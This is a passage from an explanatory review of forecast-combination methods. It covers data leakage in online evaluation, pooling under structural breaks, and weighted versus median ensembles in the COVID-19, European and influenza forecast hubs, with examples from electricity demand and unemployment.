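The full system had 8% to 44% less error than the simple average. The simple average was at a disadvantage because it gave regressions fitted to only a handful of examples the same weight as the others. A median would have been a useful comparison.

Without the fallback, the error on electricity use rose from 4.073 to 4.905, almost as high as the simple average's. On that dataset, protecting against sudden failures seems to have helped more than learning which cycle to follow.

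### Were the outcomes known in time?

An online test is realistic only if the algorithm receives each outcome no earlier than a forecaster would. This is easy to get wrong when forecasts cover many steps. For example, a 96-step forecast made at noon shares 95 target values with one made a step later. If the system updates on all 96 outcomes before making the second forecast, it has already used 95 of the values it is about to predict.

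DynaME avoids this by updating only on forecasts whose full horizon has passed, and Hong and colleagues excluded methods that break this rule. Their comparison does not include OneNet, an influential neural ensemble from 2023. According to Dhanuka and colleagues, OneNet uses online optimisation to combine a forecaster that treats each variable separately with one that models the relations between variables. The methods DynaME beat include DSOF, a 2025 attempt to remove such leaks from online evaluation.

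The weather studies are less clear. Their algorithms, as written, receive the outcome of one forecast before making the next. With one forecast a day, that is possible only for lead times of up to 24 hours. When French forecasters issue a new 84-hour forecast, the outcomes of the previous three are not yet known. For the 72-hour forecasts over India, the outcomes of the previous two are not yet known, assuming one forecast a day. Unless the software waited until these outcomes were known before using them, the weights at long lead times used information from the future.

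Using a few outcomes before they would have been known can hardly explain a 12% gain over more than 1,200 forecasts, especially since the weights changed slowly. The effect could be larger with a short window or during a ten-day cold spell. Rerunning the tests with each outcome delayed by the full lead time would measure it.

The GDP forecasts each cover only one quarter, so they do not overlap. But the first official estimate for a quarter appears about a month after it ends, and statisticians revise it later. A forecaster therefore has to wait for that estimate to include the quarter's error in the weights, and may have to correct the weights after the revisions.

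## When the regime breaks: epidemics, lockdowns and economic shocks

Under gradual drift, recent errors give some warning that the ranking of the models is changing. An abrupt change, such as the start of a lockdown or the spread of a new virus variant, gives no warning because every validation score comes from the old regime. Most of the base models may then err in the same direction, making the few that adapt quickly look like outliers.

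### After a sudden fall in level

Suppose a district's demand averages 100 megawatts, with independent noise of variance 16, until a factory closes and the average falls to 80. A slow model always forecasts 100, while a fast model repeats the latest observation, including its noise.

| Mean squared error | Before the closure | First period after | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | 16 | 416 | 416 |
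| Fast model | 32 | 432 | 32 |
| Equal weights | 20 | 420 | 120 |

No combination rule helps in the first period after the closure, because both models still forecast about 100. The slow model scored better before the closure, and even the optimal weights for the pre-closure period would give the fast model no weight. Compared with those weights, equal weights slightly increase the error before the closure but greatly reduce it afterwards.

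Hendry and Clements made this case for pooling in 2004. As Wang and colleagues explain it, the competing forecasts act as an intercept correction, which adjusts the level of a baseline forecast. In this example, the fast model moves the slow model's forecast from 100 to about 90, halfway to the new level.

Let p be the share of periods in which the slow model has not yet adjusted to an earlier break. Excluding the first period after each break, the mean squared error is 16 + 400p for the slow model, 32 for the fast one and 20 + 100p for equal weights. Equal weights therefore have a lower error than either model when p is between 1.3% and 12%.

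Elliott and Timmermann proposed a different remedy in 2005, with weights that depend on the regime. The forecaster cannot observe the regime directly and has to infer its probability from the data. If p is now the probability that the break has already happened, the best weight on the slow model is

$$w_{\text{slow}}=\frac{1}{1+25p}$$

This weight is 100% when a break is impossible, 50% when its probability is 4% and 29% when its probability is 10%, so a small chance of a large break is enough to make equal weights optimal. But the 25 in the formula is the squared size of the shift divided by the noise variance, so the forecaster has to know both how large the break would be and how likely it is, and a history with one or two breaks provides little evidence about either.

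The benefit of pooling also depends on how many models adapt. With nine slow models and one fast one, the average after the closure would be about 98 and the median would still be 100.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Epidemics are an unusually good test of ensemble strategies because many teams published forecasts every week while the regime was changing. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected these forecasts and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

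Each forecast was a set of quantiles. The hub scored it by the weighted interval score (WIS), which is twice the average quantile loss. Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by that of a baseline, adjusted for which forecasts the model submitted. The baseline repeats the latest weekly count with growing uncertainty. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The hub's ensemble was an equal-weight mean until mid-July 2020 and a median after that. The table shows the ensemble, the two best single models, the baseline and one of the least reliable models.

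| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

The ensemble had only 3% less error than the best single model, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble was the most accurate for a given state and week less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts.

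Despite overall coverage of 90%, the forecasts sometimes failed when the trend was changing fast. In selected states and waves, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. Cramer and colleagues chose these waves after the fact, and they warn that scoring models only at turning points can reward those that regularly predict dramatic changes.

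### Weights that worked for deaths and failed for cases

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether using past scores could improve on the hub's median. Every week, their trained ensembles kept the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave them exponential weights, using the temperature that would have worked best over those 12 weeks. One version took a weighted mean of the models' quantiles, and another took a weighted median.

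During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, both trained versions beat the equal-weight median for cases and for deaths. Ray and colleagues then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, the trained ensembles remained better, and the weighted median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. For cases, they did much worse than the equal-weight median. The average WIS for a state was about 2,000 cases higher with the weighted mean and about 2,400 higher with the weighted median. Since WIS grows with the counts, the huge Omicron wave probably accounts for much of these differences.

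The difference between cases and deaths comes from how consistently the same models performed best. Reported cases rise and fall before deaths do, so a model can often use them to predict a turn in deaths. A few models used this information well throughout, and performance weighting favored them. Cases had no equally useful early signal, and the models that had recently performed best were often just extending the current trend.

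In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. The trained ensemble then increased the model's weight. But Karlen-pypm kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

The untrained median failed differently, because at most two models correctly predicted the exponential growth at the start of each wave of cases, and two forecasts have almost no influence on a median of dozens. Removing outliers in advance would not have helped, because the few successful Omicron forecasts looked much like earlier forecasts of exponential growth that never occurred.

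Ray and colleagues also examined forecasts made one week before a local peak, using 159 peaks in cases and 146 in deaths. For cases, the trained ensembles were more accurate than the median in the peak week but overshot by much more in the following weeks. For deaths, they did about as well as the median. All the ensembles tended to overshoot at peaks.

Limiting the weight of any one model reduced the damage. In a retrospective test, limits of about 20% or 30% greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near peaks, but death forecasts changed little unless the limit was very low. The limits may have helped partly because a weighted median nearly matches the forecast of any model with more than half of the weight, which makes it effectively single-best selection. Ray and colleagues imposed the limit by raising the temperature until the largest weight was small enough, so the weights still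 summed to one. The hub adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022.

Intervals for cases were also far less reliable than those for deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the hub ensemble's coverage was below 50% even one week ahead. Only seven of the 22 sets of state-level forecasts, including the ensemble's, beat the baseline over the whole period. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

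### The European hub

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated a similar hub for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub began with an equal-weight mean and switched to the median in July 2021, after anomalous forecasts had made the mean's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later reconstructed four ensembles for the whole year. The weighted ones weighted each model in inverse proportion to its relative WIS. The table gives errors relative to the baseline.

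| Target and horizon | Equal-weight mean | Weighted mean | Median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
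| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

For cases, the mean was as good as the median at one and two weeks, but 44% worse at four weeks. Small differences in growth rates compound over a month, so the forecasts spread out and the highest ones pull up the mean. For deaths, the mean did worse than the baseline at three of the four horizons. Weighting the mean corrected most of this problem, presumably because the models behind the extreme forecasts had poor scores. Weighting the median did not help, and slightly raised the error at long horizons.

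The hub's 95% intervals for deaths were well calibrated from one to four weeks ahead. Its intervals for cases were well calibrated one week ahead but increasingly too narrow at longer horizons.

Ray and colleagues also tested their trained ensembles on the European forecasts, where the ensembles did worse than the median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European teams forecast only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with very few forecasts to combine. This is a weakness of the selection step, so the result does not show that deaths were harder to weight in Europe.

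Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* by choosing models separately for five countries with many submissions. Each week they kept the three, five, eight or ten best models of the previous four weeks and compared them with the median of the full pool. Average scores stayed close to those of the full median, and no version was consistently better. For deaths, selection more often made the forecasts worse.

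They also formed ensembles from all possible subsets of the regularly available models. Most of the improvement came from the first three or four members, and almost every ensemble with at least four beat the baseline. Some small ensembles beat the full pool, but the selection test suggests nobody could have identified them in time. Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median. Their pools contained no near-copies or clearly poor models, so this advice may not suit every pool.

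Smaller studies support a modest view of ensembles. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers ten weeks in late 2020, when both governments were tightening restrictions. Its ensembles had good coverage but did not clearly beat the single models. A companion study of early 2021, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found strong relative performance from ensembles, but the rebound caused by the Alpha variant was still hard to predict.

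### Three influenza seasons

Performance weights have a better record in influenza, where outbreaks return every winter. A group of forecasters used them to combine 21 models, tested the combination on seven past seasons and then used it in real time. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) report in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* that the CDC adopted this approach for the 2018/19 season.

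The CDC's current influenza ensemble is again an unweighted median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examines whether weights would have improved its forecasts of hospital admissions. The teams' models changed from year to year, so weights could not carry over from earlier seasons. Frutos and colleagues based them on scores from the previous two, four or six weeks and limited any one weight to 30%. The table shows the WIS of four of their six trained ensembles relative to the unweighted median. The last column gives the unweighted median's 95% interval coverage.

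| Forecasts | Weighted median, 2 weeks | Weighted median, 4 weeks | Weighted mean, 2 weeks | Weighted mean, 4 weeks | Coverage, unweighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 3.53 | 81% |
| National, 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 91% |
| National, 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 92% |
| States, 2022–23 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 81% |
| States, 2023–24 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 92% |
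| States, 2024–25 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 91% |

Across all six trained versions, weighting beat the unweighted median in 23 of 36 comparisons. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the unweighted median for now, because the best version differed between seasons and between national and state forecasts. Their caution seems right for the national forecasts, where one poor choice more than tripled the error. For the states, both two-week versions beat the median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. State forecasts provide many more outcomes for estimating each week's weights, although the outcomes are correlated.

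The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, and the two-week weights did best. The six-week weighted median had been the best national version a year earlier, with 9% less error than the unweighted median. In 2024–25 it had 8% more error than the unweighted median. A short window suits a turbulent season, but forecasters have to choose the window before they know what kind of season it will be.

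### Recognising the phase of an epidemic

A model that fails at every peak may still be the best one during growth. In the COVID-19 forecasts from *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, adding one experimental growth-rate model raised the error of some ensembles by up to 50% near the December peak, but the model was better than average towards the end of the season.

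A forecaster can weight models by how well they did in earlier periods that resembled the present one, rather than by how well they did last month. This extends the feature-based weights described earlier to the phases of a single series. *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* introduced influenza model weights that depend on features observed when the forecast is made. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* used a related method that estimates the best weights for the context of each forecast, and this improved its developers' forecasts in every case they tried.

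In 2023, Adiga and colleagues gave COVID-19 models different weights in different phases of a wave and reported better case forecasts during rapid growth. In a 2024 study of influenza in Hong Kong, where it has no regular season, Tsang and colleagues found that continually updated weights beat a simple average of the two best models.

Ray and colleagues consider weights based on recent trends the most promising direction for models with a long record. They calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week of the pandemic, and these changed greatly from week to week. A 12-week average of past scores can't follow such changes. Phase-based weights could, but only if the models behave similarly in each wave. The influenza studies had data from many past seasons, whereas a new pandemic has only a few waves, each with different variants, restrictions and levels of immunity.

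The forecaster also has to recognise the phase in time. Ray and colleagues defined a local peak as a week with a higher value than any of the five weeks before or after it, so forecasters cannot identify a peak until five weeks later. Results for forecasts made "just before the peak" show how a method fails, but forecasters cannot use them to decide when to switch methods.

Some turning points can still be predicted. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the Australian forecasts correctly predicted a rise in cases from new Omicron variants while cases were still falling. But for the first Omicron wave, their predicted peak was one to two weeks too late.

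### Real-time forecasts and later reconstructions

In all the hub studies, teams issued their individual forecasts before the outcomes were known, but the studies differ in when the researchers combined those forecasts.

| Study | Combined in real time | Reconstructed or chosen later |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | hub ensemble | choice of waves |
| Ray and colleagues | weighted median, US | limits on the weights |
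| Sherratt and colleagues | hub ensemble | the four ensembles compared |
| Becker and colleagues | none | all ensembles |
| Frutos and colleagues | unweighted median | all trained ensembles |

The main comparison by Ray and colleagues is the strongest evidence about weighting, since they fixed the methods before the test period. This mattered because, had they stopped at the end of development, they would have concluded that training improves case forecasts.

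Reconstructions can also go wrong by using revised data. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths. A few days later, the data providers spread those deaths over earlier weeks. Weights computed from the corrected series would reflect scores that forecasters could not have known at the time. Ray and colleagues therefore trained every ensemble on the data available on the day of the forecast. The methods' relative performance was similar when they excluded forecasts affected by reporting anomalies from the evaluation.

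### Electricity demand and unemployment

A lockdown can make every model of electricity demand wrong at once. Suppose three models forecast 98, 100 and 103 megawatts and demand is 85. Their equal-weight average misses by 15.3 megawatts. Selecting the best model would still miss by 13, so reweighting can remove at most 2.3 megawatts of the error. If the utility instead subtracts last week's average error of 14 from every forecast, the equal-weight average misses by only 1.3.

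Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude followed this order in their study of French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown. They first adapted the base models by updating the coefficients as new data arrived and by using data from Italy, where an earlier lockdown had provided examples of the new regime before France had any. They then combined the adapted models using online weights. Adaptation greatly reduced the errors, and combining the models reduced them further.

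The same limit applies to epidemics, where all the ensembles overshot the peaks in cases because most of their members did. In both domains, reweighting helps only if some model in the pool has already adapted. The median's advantage over the mean is less general. It was large in the COVID-19 hubs, where anyone could submit a forecast and some submissions contained software errors. A utility that checks its own models should have fewer such failures, and taking the median may discard the forecast from the one model that has adapted to the lockdown.

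Estimated weights can also fail when they do not sum to one. In the survey test by Su and colleagues, stacking did far worse than the simple average on current-quarter changes in unemployment. Its shrunken coefficients did not have to sum to one, which makes little difference in ordinary quarters, when unemployment hardly changes. But if the coefficients sum to 0.7 and every forecaster expects a rise of 10 percentage points, the combined forecast is a rise of only 7 points. This probably caused much of the error in spring 2020, when forecasters already knew that unemployment was soaring.
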